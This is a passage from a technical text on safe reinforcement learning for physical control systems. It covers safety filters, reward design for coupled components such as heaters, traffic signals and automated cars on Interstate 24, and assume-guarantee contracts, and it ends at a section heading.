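Behind a perfect safety filter, the reward can leave safety out. Suppose the car's reward at each step is minus its distance from the obstacle, with no penalty for collisions. The best safe behaviour is to accelerate hard, brake at the last possible moment and stop just short of the obstacle. A policy that commands full acceleration in every state produces this behaviour, because the filter does all the braking.

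Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A small two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, or drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. They trained two versions of an approximate filter. The first predicted what would happen if the car took an action and then performed a fallback manoeuvre. It could prove an action safe because a stopped car stays safe, and it allowed no violations in either task across five training runs. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of how safe the car was. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard methods that used no filter. Policies trained behind either filter ended with returns at least as high as those of the two standard methods.

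This is good support for the theorem, but the tests were easy for the filters. The walls and pillars never moved. The predicting version presumably used the benchmark's own simulator, so it would have had no modelling error. For the neural version, the team tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best results.

### Where the conditions fail

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the filter, the plant's behaviour and the reward don't change over time, and that every run starts inside the safe set. Each of these assumptions can fail in a real plant.

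The car's filter is perfect only if its model of the brakes is right. If a wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, a filter that starts braking at 40 metres lets the car hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has the same weakness. If the tank does something that the coarse model rules out, that counts as a win for the controller in the game, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds. For example, the shield could correctly apply its model and allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and an inflow of 3 litres per second could then overflow the tank.

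An over-cautious filter reduces performance instead. The same proof then guarantees only the best policy the filter allows, which may be poor. Suppose a filter protects the boiler by limiting each heater to 2 kW at all times. On the mild day, room 2 needs only 1 kW, so heater 1 could safely use its full 3 kW to warm a cold room. Using the room model from earlier sections, warming room 1 from 17 to 20 °C takes about 1.4 hours at 3 kW and 2.6 hours at 2 kW, and training cannot recover the difference while the filter imposes this limit.

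A filter that caps the heaters' combined power at 4 kW avoids this, but it has other gaps. If running the boiler at full output for hours is also dangerous, the filter still allows it and $r_1$ doesn't discourage it. The filter's designer also has to decide how to divide the cut between the heaters. On the freezing morning, cutting only heater 2's power would protect the boiler as well as cutting both heaters equally, but it could leave room 2 at 10 °C. Room 2's comfort appears in neither the filter's limits nor $r_1$, so the theorem's guarantees don't cover it.

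The assumption that the system starts in a safe state matters most after something has already gone wrong. If a car rounds a bend at 20 m/s and there is an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the car is already outside the safe set, and the filter can only reduce the damage.

If heater 2 also has a learned component, heater 1's filtered plant changes whenever heater 2's policy does (the non-stationarity described earlier), and the claims about convergence and optimality no longer apply. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the result to two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If both sides act behind perfect filters, then at an equilibrium of the filtered game, neither side could do better by switching to another safe policy. In a simulated contest between four-legged robots, their method won more often than eight alternatives. But two heaters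 aren't opponents in this sense, and an equilibrium between them can be bad for both rooms.

Building the filter can also bring back the difficulty of designing a reward with many terms. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter with a five-term reward, which has as many terms as the undivided reward for heater 1. The terms include a fixed penalty for each violation and another for changing the controller's command. This work is easier to justify for a filter, because one filter can serve many policies as long as the plant and its hazards stay the same, but someone still has to balance safety against interference.

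### Learning to lean on the filter

The car policy that always commands full acceleration is optimal behind its filter but disastrous without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested how often real training produces this dependence. (Run time assurance is another name for safety filtering.) They trained 880 agents with two learning algorithms on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. They used simplex and barrier filters, each in explicit and implicit versions.

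Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in five configurations. Two had no filter, and one of those added a penalty for breaking a safety limit. The other three used a filter, either by itself, with a penalty whenever it intervened, or with its corrected action recorded as though the agent had chosen it. They repeated each configuration with ten random seeds and tested every finished policy with the filter on and off. When they tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning on equal terms, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

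These are the docking results for one algorithm, PPO, with an implicit simplex filter:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The first row shows clear dependence on the filter, and the last shows none. The pendulum policies trained with the same algorithm and filter, with or without the penalty, also did as well without the filter as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, partly by chance, since dependence varied between random seeds. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely.

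A policy can depend on its safety filter even if removing the filter barely changes its success rate. Policies trained for 2D docking with an explicit simplex filter and no penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it. But the filter had intervened in about 242 of 349 steps per run, and without it the spacecraft broke a speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps. With a penalty, interventions fell to about one per run and the success rate stayed about the same, although docking took twice as many steps.

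The filter didn't cover every hazard either. Its speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, but by the paper's formula it still allows 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. Inside that distance, any speed above 0.2 m/s counts as a crash. The filter therefore didn't make the reward's crash penalty redundant.

Hamilton and colleagues rank training without a filter, but with a penalty for violations, as the most effective approach overall. Their main criterion was how well a policy performs without a filter, which favours policies trained that way. This criterion is right only for a plant that will run unfiltered. They recommend using a filter with a penalty for interventions when training has to be safe throughout.

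### Chattering

A policy and a filter can also produce chattering, in which commands jump back and forth because the policy repeatedly pushes toward a limit and the filter overrides it each time. A car with an unlatched simplex filter could do this near an obstacle. The backup brakes, the policy accelerates once the car is safe, and the backup brakes again.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, blame chattering on controllers that engineers design without considering the filter, and tested three changes to training. The filter corrects the learner's actions during training, the reward includes a penalty for the size of each correction, and every training run starts from a state that the filter can certify as safe. The modified reward is

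$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{proposed} - u_{safe} \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

The test task was a drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so a drone that tracked the path perfectly would run into the filter on every lap. In simulation, the highest possible return was 250. *Safety Filtering While Training* gives these averages, where a lower figure for roughness means smoother commands:

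| How the policy was trained | Return with filter | Return without filter | Roughness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

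The policy trained without a filter lost about a tenth of its return when the team added one. Policies trained with the filter performed better behind it and flew more smoothly. The drone also broke a limit in only 0.22% of training steps with the filter, compared with 83% without it.

The three changes gained less against a better baseline. Policies trained without a filter but with a moderate fixed penalty for each violation scored 210.3 behind the filter, only slightly below the best result in the table. On a real drone, where the maximum score was 375, the best filtered training scored 316 and unfiltered training scored 264. Unfiltered training with a penalty for violations scored 312, with smoother commands. Most of the gain on the real drone therefore came from giving the policy some information about the limits during training, which can be done with either a filter or a penalty. The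 filter did make training safer, which matters if training happens on real equipment.

*FAITH* (2026), a method that learns the filter and the policy together, provides more evidence for training behind the filter. Removing the filter's effect from the policy's training lowered returns, because the policy didn't adapt, and made safety slightly worse.

### Optimal with the filter, helpless without it

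The theorem and the experiments are compatible on whether filtering harms the learner because they cover different situations. Oh and colleagues compare policies that run behind the filter they trained with. Hamilton and colleagues measure what happens after the filter is removed, and the third column of the drone table shows results for the same situation. The theorem does not cover that case, so a drop from 212.6 to 11.2 is consistent with it.

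The chattering results don't contradict the theorem either. The worst chattering came from policies that had never trained with the filter, so the theorem's conditions didn't hold. Even an optimal policy might chatter, though, if the reward has no term for smooth commands and nothing else limits wear.

Alshiekh and colleagues had already concluded in 2017 that the shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the reward punishes unsafe choices. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say the same about their filter. Even their policies trained with $\alpha = 10$ or $\alpha = 100$ broke some limits once the filter was removed.

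This changes how much protection the filter provides. If the filter intervenes once a year, when the controller makes a mistake, it can count as one of the independent defences that HSE asks for. But if it intervenes in two thirds of all steps, it is doing part of the ordinary control, so its failure can start an accident. The plant then needs another layer of protection behind the filter, such as heater 1's cut-out, and operators can't treat switching the filter off for maintenance as a minor change.

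### Should the reward penalise the filter's interventions?

A penalty for interventions reduces dependence on the filter and also helps the learner find the optimal policy, a problem the theorem doesn't address. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call the difficulty action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When the car reaches its limit, the filter turns every proposal, from gentle braking to full acceleration, into full braking. These proposals all lead to the same next state and reward, so their Q-values are equal and the learner can't tell which are closer to being safe.

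The effect can stall training. In a simulated drone example from Markgraf and colleagues, a policy kept proposing unsafe actions for 50 updates, and the filtered action was still not the best safe one. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction gives the learner a direction to improve in, unlike a fixed penalty, which is the same for small and large corrections. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better.

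Which action the learner records also matters. PPO improves its policy using the probability that the policy gave to each action, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that the learner must record its own proposed action, not the filter's replacement. This may explain why Hamilton and colleagues' fifth configuration, which recorded the replacement, did so badly with PPO, never succeeding in 2D docking with an explicit simplex filter.

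In theory, if the filter is perfect, the penalty doesn't lower the best safe policy's return, because that policy can avoid the penalty by proposing only safe actions. In practice, learning algorithms add randomness to their proposals, and a policy that operates close to a limit is penalized whenever a random proposal crosses it. A large penalty weight therefore teaches the policy to stay farther from the limit. The drone's return with the filter fell from 214.1 to 202.4 as $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 100, and the spacecraft took twice as long to dock.

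The penalty also puts a safety term and its weight back into the reward. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the distance between the proposed and filtered actions without an adjustable weight, so the scale of the task reward determines how much the penalty matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and adds a term to the training objective that pulls the policy's proposed actions towards the filtered ones, though this term still competes with the task.

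A penalty on filter interventions may be harder to get right with several learners. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) includes a comparison method that penalises interventions and also penalises both agents when a pair gets too close. With three agents and four obstacles, agents trained this way reached at most 13% of their goals, even with the filter on. This is weak evidence against penalties, because the researchers tried only three penalty weights, with a single trial run per setting, and chose the largest because it gave the fewest collisions.

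In the two-room plant, the argument that the penalty does no harm fails when the heaters share a filter. Suppose the filter caps the boiler at 4 kW by cutting both requests by the same amount, and the PID loop on heater 2 requests up to 3 kW while its room is cold. On the freezing morning, heater 1 gets 2 kW if it requests 3 kW, and both rooms settle at 15 °C. If heater 1 instead requests the 2 kW it was getting, the filter cuts its power to 1.5 kW.

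Heater 1 can avoid corrections only by asking for 1.5 kW, which leaves its own room at 10 °C and room 2 at 20 °C. With a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared correction in kW, asking for 3 kW earns $-25 - \alpha$ at each step once the temperatures settle, and asking for 1.5 kW earns −100. If heater 1 can also request amounts in between, its best policy is to ask for the full 3 kW while $\alpha$ is below 50 and to drop to 1.5 kW when $\alpha$ reaches about 80. A modest change in $\alpha$ therefore decides whether both rooms are cold or only room 1 is. The boiler is equally safe in both cases, and the penalty contains no information about the temperature in room 2.

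## Can a local reward be made to count its effects on the rest of the system?

The intervention penalty on the shared filter went wrong because it contained no information about room 2. Designers can add such information to a local reward in several ways, but each requires someone to know more about the rest of the plant and makes the reward less simple.

A boiler with rounder numbers makes the methods easier to compare. It supplies two heaters, both with learned components. Each unit of heat is worth 2, each unit drawn above the boiler's capacity of 10 costs 5, and each heater can draw up to 8 units. If the heaters draw $x_1$ and $x_2$, the global value is

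$$G = 2(x_1+x_2) - 5\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-10)$$

With purely local rewards of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, each heater draws 8, which gives it the maximum local reward of 16. But the total draw of 16 exceeds the capacity by 6, so the global value is only 32 − 30 = 2. A total draw of 10 would give a global value of 20.

### Difference rewards

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a general approach to this problem, which they set out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. In its best-known form, part $i$ of the system receives the difference reward

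$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

where $a_i$ is the part's own action, $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other parts, and $c_i$ is a fixed default action, such as switching off. The reward measures how much the part's action adds to the global value compared with the default. If heater 2 draws 8, these are the figures for heater 1:

| Heater 1's draw | Global value | Global value with heater 1 off | Difference reward |
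|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 | −5 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | −14 |

The third column is constant because heater 1's draw can't affect what would happen with heater 1 off. Any change in its draw therefore changes the difference reward and the global value by the same amount:

$$D_i(a_i) - D_i(a_i') = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i})$$

Wolpert and Tumer call a component's reward factored if raising it always benefits the whole system. According to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, subtracting any term from the system's reward gives a factored reward, as long as the term does not depend on the component's own action.

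In the table, heater 1 does best by drawing 2. Heater 2 then does best by staying at 8, so the plant settles at a total of 10 and a value of 20.

The proof compares two actions of one part while the others stay fixed, but learners often change their actions at the same time. If both heaters start at 8 and adjust at the same moment, both drop to 2. The total is then 4, so both go back to 8, and they can keep alternating. Taking turns or moving in small steps prevents this.

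Difference rewards also can't improve on a poor global objective. Draws of 2 and 8 give the same $G$ as draws of 5 and 5 here, because $G$ doesn't include fairness. A plant can also get stuck where only a joint change would help. Suppose $G$ is 20 when both heaters run on cooler water, 18 when both run on hot water, and 5 when one runs on each. If both start on hot water, switching either heater alone lowers $G$ by 13, so neither switches.

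### Why not give every part the global value?

Giving each learner $G$ itself would also satisfy the condition, without requiring a default case, but each learner's own contribution would be hard to detect among the others'. Suppose a boiler with plenty of spare capacity has 50 heaters, and the draws of 49 of them each vary independently by about 2 units from one trial to the next. Their combined effect on $G$ varies by about 28, while an extra unit from the remaining heater, heater 1, adds only 2. Heater 1's learner would have to average about 200 trials to shrink the noise to the size of that effect. With the difference reward, the other heaters' contributions cancel out completely and heater 1 receives $2x_1$.

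*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes the subtraction as removing some of the noise caused by other parts' activity. Wolpert and Tumer use "learnability" for the degree to which a reward depends only on the part's own action. A purely local reward is highly learnable but may not be factored, while the global value is factored but hard to learn from. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, no set of rewards can be both factored and perfectly learnable for every part. For example, once the 50 heaters approach the boiler's limit, heater 1's difference reward has to depend on the others' draws, because the harm from an extra unit depends on them too.

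The same paper compares two options for what to subtract. The "aristocrat utility" uses the average over the actions the part might have taken, which gives the best learnability but is harder to calculate. The "wonderful life utility" uses one fixed default, as in the table. It is easier to calculate than the aristocrat utility and usually still much easier to learn from than the global value.

### Getting the default case right

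No sensor can measure the subtracted term, because it describes something that didn't happen. In the 4 kW plant on the freezing morning, let $G$ be minus the sum of the two rooms' squared errors. With heater 1 off, heater 2 would take 2.5 kW and hold room 2 at 20 °C, while room 1 would fall to −5 °C, so $G$ in this default case is −625. If heater 1 takes 2 kW, both rooms settle at 15 °C and its difference reward is −50 + 625 = 575. If it takes 2.5 kW, the reward is −100 + 625 = 525, so the difference reward correctly favours 2 kW.

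Now suppose an engineer skips part of this calculation and uses room 2's measured temperature in the default case. Room 2's error then appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

$$-(T_1-20)^2 + 625$$

This is the original local reward plus a constant, so heater 1 goes back to taking 2.5 kW. The mistake is easy to make because the plant's records include room 2's actual temperature but not the temperature it would have had.

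In a plant that changes slowly, the default case may also extend over hours. In a simulator, the engineer can rerun those hours with heater 1 off. On a real plant, the engineer needs a model of the other room and of how its controller would have reacted.

### Charging for the boiler

A price can replace much of this knowledge. Dual decomposition is a standard optimisation method that splits a problem with a shared limit into separate problems joined only by a price. Let $J_i(Q_i)$ be the cost of discomfort in room $i$ when its heater takes $Q_i$ kW. The joint problem is to minimise $J_1(Q_1) + J_2(Q_2)$ while keeping $Q_1 + Q_2 \le 4$. Adding a charge $\lambda$ for each kW gives

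$$J_1(Q_1) + J_2(Q_2) + \lambda\,(Q_1 + Q_2 - 4)$$

For a given price, each heater can minimise its own $J_i(Q_i) + \lambda Q_i$ without any information about the other room. A coordinator then compares the total demand with the limit and updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + s\,(Q_1 + Q_2 - 4)\big)$$

where $s$ is a step size. The price rises while demand exceeds 4 kW and falls when there is capacity to spare, much like the integral term of a PID loop.

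On the freezing morning, each room's squared error is $100(2.5 - Q_i)^2$, so at price $\lambda$ each heater takes $2.5 - \lambda/200$ kW. At a price of zero, total demand is 5 kW. With a step size of 50, the price rises to 50, then 75, then 87.5, and total demand falls to 4.5, 4.25 and 4.125 kW. At the final price of 100, each heater takes 2 kW and both rooms are at 15 °C. On the mild day, the price stays at zero, so the local reward returns to its original form.

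The coordinator needs only the total demand and the limit, and each heater needs only the price. A learned component also has to receive the price as an input and train over the whole range of prices, as it does with setpoints.

This method also has conditions. If the step size exceeds 200 in this example, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the price never settles. The coordinator also has to wait for the heaters to respond before it changes the price again. Finally, the costs need some curvature. In the example with 10 units of capacity, each unit of heat is always worth 2, so both heaters draw 8 at any price below 2 and nothing at any price above it. At exactly 2, any draw up to 8 earns a heater the same reward, so the price alone can't bring the total to 10.

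Prices also depend on the scale of each reward. Multiplying room 2's reward by ten makes the price settle at about 182, which leaves room 1 at 11 °C and room 2 at 19 °C.

### Rewards that include the neighbours

In a large network, it is easier to count only the effects on adjacent parts. A well-known example is the use of pressure in traffic signal control. The pressure of a movement through a junction is the number of vehicles waiting to make it minus the number on the road they would enter. Suppose 20 cars are waiting to go east onto a road that already holds 18, and 10 are waiting to go north onto a road that holds 1. A signal that counts only its own queues would give the green light to the eastbound cars. But the eastbound pressure is 2 and the northbound pressure is 9, so a signal that uses pressure would give it to the northbound cars.

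Pressure can be calculated using only vehicle counts from the roads adjoining a junction. Vehicles on the outgoing road form the next signal's queue, so the local calculation includes part of the neighbour's queue. Traffic engineers had already used pressure in a hand-written rule before PressLight, a learned signal controller from 2019, used the negative of the junction's pressure as its reward. The hand-written rule is proven to keep queues under control whenever any signal plan could, but the proof relies on idealised assumptions, such as roads that never fill up. The proof doesn't cover a learned policy just because its reward contains pressure.

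More recent work has used rewards of this type on a real motorway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The controllers share one policy and have set the speed limits on overhead signs every 30 seconds since March 2024. Each controller receives the traffic speed and density (the share of time that vehicles occupy the sensor) near its own sign and near the next sign upstream. It also receives the limit just set for the next sign downstream.

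The team's earlier paper, *MARVEL* (2023), describes the reward, which has three terms. One penalises a sign that shows more than 30 mph when traffic is moving at 35 mph or less. Another rewards higher traffic speeds. The neighbour term penalises a sign whose limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, because drivers approaching a jam should slow down in small steps. The team found the weights, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, by automated search. An earlier version also included global terms, but local terms alone performed better. This result fits the argument about learnability, though it comes from only one team working on one road.

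The neighbour term didn't guarantee compliance with the 10 mph rule in American road standards. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove every action that would break the rule before the policy selects one. This works because the policy sets the signs in order, starting with the one furthest downstream.

A rule that compares neighbouring signs in pairs can miss a problem involving three. Limits of 30, 60 and 50 mph, in the order drivers meet them, satisfy the 10 mph rule because it restricts only drops in the limit. But they encourage drivers to speed up briefly and then brake. A separate guard checks for this pattern and lowers the middle sign to 50.

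After forbidden actions were removed, signs with the usual 70 mph maximum displayed the policy's choice unchanged about 98% of the time. That average includes many hours of light traffic. In the eastbound rush hour, the figure was 86.5%, mostly because another guard corrected limits that were too far from the actual traffic speed.

The learned controller gave correct warnings of slow traffic 14% more often than the earlier rule-based one and responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. The crash rate fell by 26% in a preliminary before-and-after comparison, but the "before" period had no variable speed limits, so the comparison provides little evidence about the learned policy or its reward.

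### Keeping rewards local but training together

LOMAQ, the main algorithm in *Locality Matters*, keeps the local rewards as they are and changes how the parts learn from them. During training, a central program has access to every part's state, action and reward. Each part learns to score its own possible actions, and the program learns to combine those scores to predict the future reward of each group of parts. It must combine them so that raising any part's score never lowers a group's predicted reward.

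If the real plant fits this rule, each part can choose its own highest-scoring action after training, without a central program, and the combination will be the best for the whole system. Smaller groups also make learning easier. Ten parts with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but only 50 individual ones. For a simplified one-step problem, *Locality Matters* proves a bound on lost reward that grows with the square root of the number of individual actions.

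The rule fails for the boiler with 10 units of capacity. When heater 2 draws 2, heater 1 should draw 8 rather than 2, because the global value is then 20 instead of 8. When heater 2 draws 8, heater 1 should draw 2 rather than 8. No fixed score for heater 1's draws can rank 8 above 2 in the first case and 2 above 8 in the second. The method needs an input that distinguishes the two cases, such as heater 2's demand, but adding one makes the policy less local.

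LOMAQ can also work from a global reward alone, by learning local rewards that add up to it. The designer then doesn't have to write the local rewards by hand, but still has to write the global one.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of a reward that counts effects on others took place on the same interstate in November 2022. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controller, which ran on as many as 100 Nissan Rogues during the morning rush hour. The aim was to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which grow through the string instability described earlier. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow gently instead of braking, so the cars behind it use less fuel.

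The team trained the policy in a one-lane simulator, where the lead car repeated a drive recorded on Interstate 24. The reward went through five versions:

| Version | Fuel counted in the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | The car's own, with a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most policies made fuel economy worse |
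| 3 | The car's own and that of 24 human-driven cars behind it | No crashes, and miles per gallon up by 20% for all the cars and 27% for the automated one |
| 4 | As in version 3, with a small penalty for large gaps | Reasonable gaps, and gains of 23% and 27% |
| 5 (deployed) | As in version 3, with a penalty for departing from a target speed | Reasonable gaps, and a gain of 23% for all the cars |

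In version 1, every term in the reward was a penalty, so a crash stopped the penalties by ending the run. Version 2 showed the problem with a local objective more directly, because where a policy saved fuel for its own car, the traffic as a whole used no less.

Jang and colleagues wanted to save fuel for every vehicle on the road, not just the automated ones, so they added the fuel use of the following cars to the reward. With this change, a car is no longer rewarded for saving its own fuel by making the cars behind it use more. But the table doesn't prove that this change alone produced the improvement, because version 3 also made the learner look further ahead and gave it the past speeds of the car in front.

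The deployed reward at each step was

$$r_t = 1 - \big(k_1 \bar E_t + k_2\,(v_t - v_t^{target})^2 + k_3\,a_t^2 + k_4\,g_t\big)$$

where $\bar E_t$ is the average fuel use of the automated car and the cars behind it, $v_t$ is the automated car's speed, $a_t$ is its acceleration, and $g_t$ is 1 whenever the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The four coefficients $k$ set the weight of each penalty. The reward can leave out the cars in front because the automated car's driving has no effect on them, at least in the simulator. This is the same reason that a difference reward can subtract a term without changing which action is best.

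A central program called the speed planner supplied the target speed. It ran on a server and used commercial traffic data, which gave average speeds over segments of 500 to 800 metres and were about three minutes old. The cars didn't communicate with each other, but the planner gave them some information about traffic that their own sensors couldn't detect.

### Saving fuel by driving slowly

Before the road test, the team compared candidate controllers in simulated traffic with one automated car in every 25. These are the results with one of the two versions of the speed planner:

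| Traffic | Policy | Change in fuel use per mile | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | No automated cars | – | 11.6 |
| Bottleneck | Low-speed policy | −6.7% | 12.7 |
| Bottleneck | High-speed policy | −0.9% | 12.0 |
| Stop-and-go wave | No automated cars | – | 40.1 |
| Stop-and-go wave | Low-speed policy | −18.5% | 39.5 |
| Stop-and-go wave | High-speed policy | +1.4% | 40.2 |
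| Free flow | No automated cars | – | 71.9 |
| Free flow | Low-speed policy | −25.1% | 52.1 |
| Free flow | High-speed policy | about 0 | 72.1 |

The low-speed policy did well in congestion. It also saved the most fuel in free-flowing traffic, but it did this by slowing everybody down when there was no wave to smooth. A ten-mile drive would take 11.5 minutes instead of 8.3.

The reward counted the following drivers' fuel but not their time. Cars generally use less fuel per mile at 52 mph than at 72, so slowing the whole line scored well, even with a penalty for departing from the planner's target speed. The team fixed this outside the reward, by deploying a controller that used the low-speed policy below 60 mph and the high-speed policy above it. In free flow, the controller performed the same as the high-speed policy. This was sensible, but it means that the controller relied partly on a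 hand-written switch to account for what other drivers want.

### On the road

The learned policy chose a maximum speed and one of three following distances for the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, which operated the accelerator and brakes with its standard safety functions. Software kept each requested speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always between 20 and 73 mph. A trained driver sat in every car.

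The supporting systems caused more trouble than the policy. On the Wednesday of the test week, the speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday it responded slowly or not at all because its queries had become too demanding. Friday was the only day when 100 cars ran the learned controller with no reported problems.

Jang and colleagues couldn't measure how much fuel the experiment saved, because nobody knows how traffic would have moved without the automated cars. Traffic also varied too much from day to day for a direct comparison. Instead, they used roadside cameras to track vehicles on a 4.2-mile stretch and compared those just behind an automated car with those further back. The vehicles close behind drove at steadier speeds and used less fuel. On Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 10.2 within 300 metres of an automated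 car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

These results are consistent with smoothing, but they have other possible explanations. Average speed was also lower close behind the automated cars, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if no wave has been smoothed. The distance to an automated car could also depend on the lane or the time of day. The fuel figures are estimates based on each vehicle's type and motion, so the project's energy results rely heavily on the accuracy of its energy models, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) points out.

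A learned reward also wasn't the only way to smooth traffic. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that, during the same experiment, a single car with a hand-designed controller reduced speed oscillations in dense traffic. The learned low-speed policy saved more fuel in the simulated stop-and-go wave, 18.5% compared with about 9 to 15% for hand-designed controllers, but this comparison seems to rest on a single recorded drive.

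### How much of the global objective comes back?

Heater 1's original local reward had one term and no weights. The reward for the cars had four penalties, four coefficients and a switch at 60 mph, and the reward for the speed signs had three weights. Both are close to the undivided heating reward, which had five weights. A difference reward requires the entire global objective, with all its weights, before training can start. Designers who divided a reward because they could not agree on those weights would therefore still have to agree on them.

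A controller can run on local inputs even if its training reward counts effects elsewhere in the system. The deployed cars had no information about the 24 vehicles behind them, because only the simulator needed to calculate those vehicles' fuel use. Jang and colleagues describe another experiment that supports this division between training and operation. A hand-designed controller with live information about the traffic ahead cut energy use by an average of 16.6% across ten simulated scenarios. A policy that learned to imitate it using only measurements of its own car and the car in front still cut energy use by 14.5%.

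This arrangement depends on the simulated neighbours behaving like the real ones. The policy learned to help 24 simulated human drivers. If cars with adaptive cruise control replace many human drivers on the road, the best way to help may change, and no sensor on the car would detect the difference.

Putting a price on the boiler's capacity keeps the reward simplest, because it adds only one term and needs no model of the other room. It is probably the easiest fix for the freezing morning. But it does nothing about other shared hazards, such as running the boiler at full output for too long. The heaters also request 5 kW before the price has risen, so the boiler still needs a limiter that works regardless of what they have learned.

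## Can the parts be checked separately and the whole trusted?

Testing a plant with learned components only as a whole, to decide whether it is safe to run, quickly becomes impractical. If each of ten parts has ten operating conditions worth testing, the whole plant has ten billion combinations, but testing the parts one at a time covers only a hundred conditions. Engineers therefore check the parts separately and write down how they fit together. This works for the properties they write down, as long as they also write down everything each part depends on.

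### Guarantees with conditions

An assume-guarantee contract states that a part will behave in a certain way provided that its inputs stay within certain bounds. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) defines a contract as a pair $(D, \Omega)$, where $D$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\Omega$ is the set of acceptable combinations of input and output. A part satisfies the contract if

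$$(d, y) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } d \in D \text{ and every output } y \text{ it can produce from } d$$

For inputs outside $D$, the contract guarantees nothing.

With the door between the rooms closed, a contract for heater 1 might assume that the outside temperature is at least −5 °C, the setpoint is between 15 and 20 °C, the thermometer is accurate to half a degree, and the boiler can supply 2.5 kW. It would guarantee that room 1 settles within a degree of its setpoint and that heater 1 never draws more than 2.5 kW.

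If heater 2 has the same contract, an engineer can find the freezing-morning problem with simple arithmetic. Each contract assumes that 2.5 kW is available, but the boiler can't supply 5 kW in total. The contracts are compatible if each heater assumes only 2 kW and draws no more than that. At −5 °C, however, they can then guarantee only about 15 °C in each room.

A contract can also fail because of an assumption that nobody wrote down. Suppose the doorway is open, with the cross-effects of 1.2 described earlier, and engineers have tested heater 1's learned policy a thousand times with loop 2 running. The policy held room 1 within a degree every time. Then heater 2's cut-out trips. All four written assumptions still hold, so under the contract room 1 should stay near its setpoint. But the policy drives the temperature away from the setpoint, because its corrections have the wrong sign when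 loop 2 is off. The tests supported only a narrower contract that also assumed loop 2 was always running.

Adding that assumption makes the contract accurate, but heater 1 then has no guarantee while loop 2 is off. Engineers need a second contract for that case, perhaps for a PID loop tuned to run heater 1 alone.

Engineers can also calculate compatible bounds for the subsystems. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) treats the influence of neighbouring subsystems as a disturbance. The method computes the largest disturbance under which each subsystem still meets its own specification, then uses this limit to adjust the assumptions and guarantees step by step. The examples include a simulated microgrid, a small power network that here runs on direct current.

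A simplified two-room version shows how this can succeed or fail. Suppose each room can drift from its setpoint by 0.4 °C plus half of the other room's drift. Room 1 then stays within 1 °C of its setpoint if room 2 stays within $(1-0.4)/0.5 = 1.2$ °C, so a guarantee of 1 °C for each room works. If the fraction is nine tenths instead of a half, room 1 is guaranteed to stay within 1 °C only if room 2 stays within 0.67 °C. Guaranteeing that for room 2 would require keeping room 1 within 0.3 °C, which is impossible because room 1 can drift by 0.4 °C even if room 2 does not drift.

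### When circular reasoning is sound

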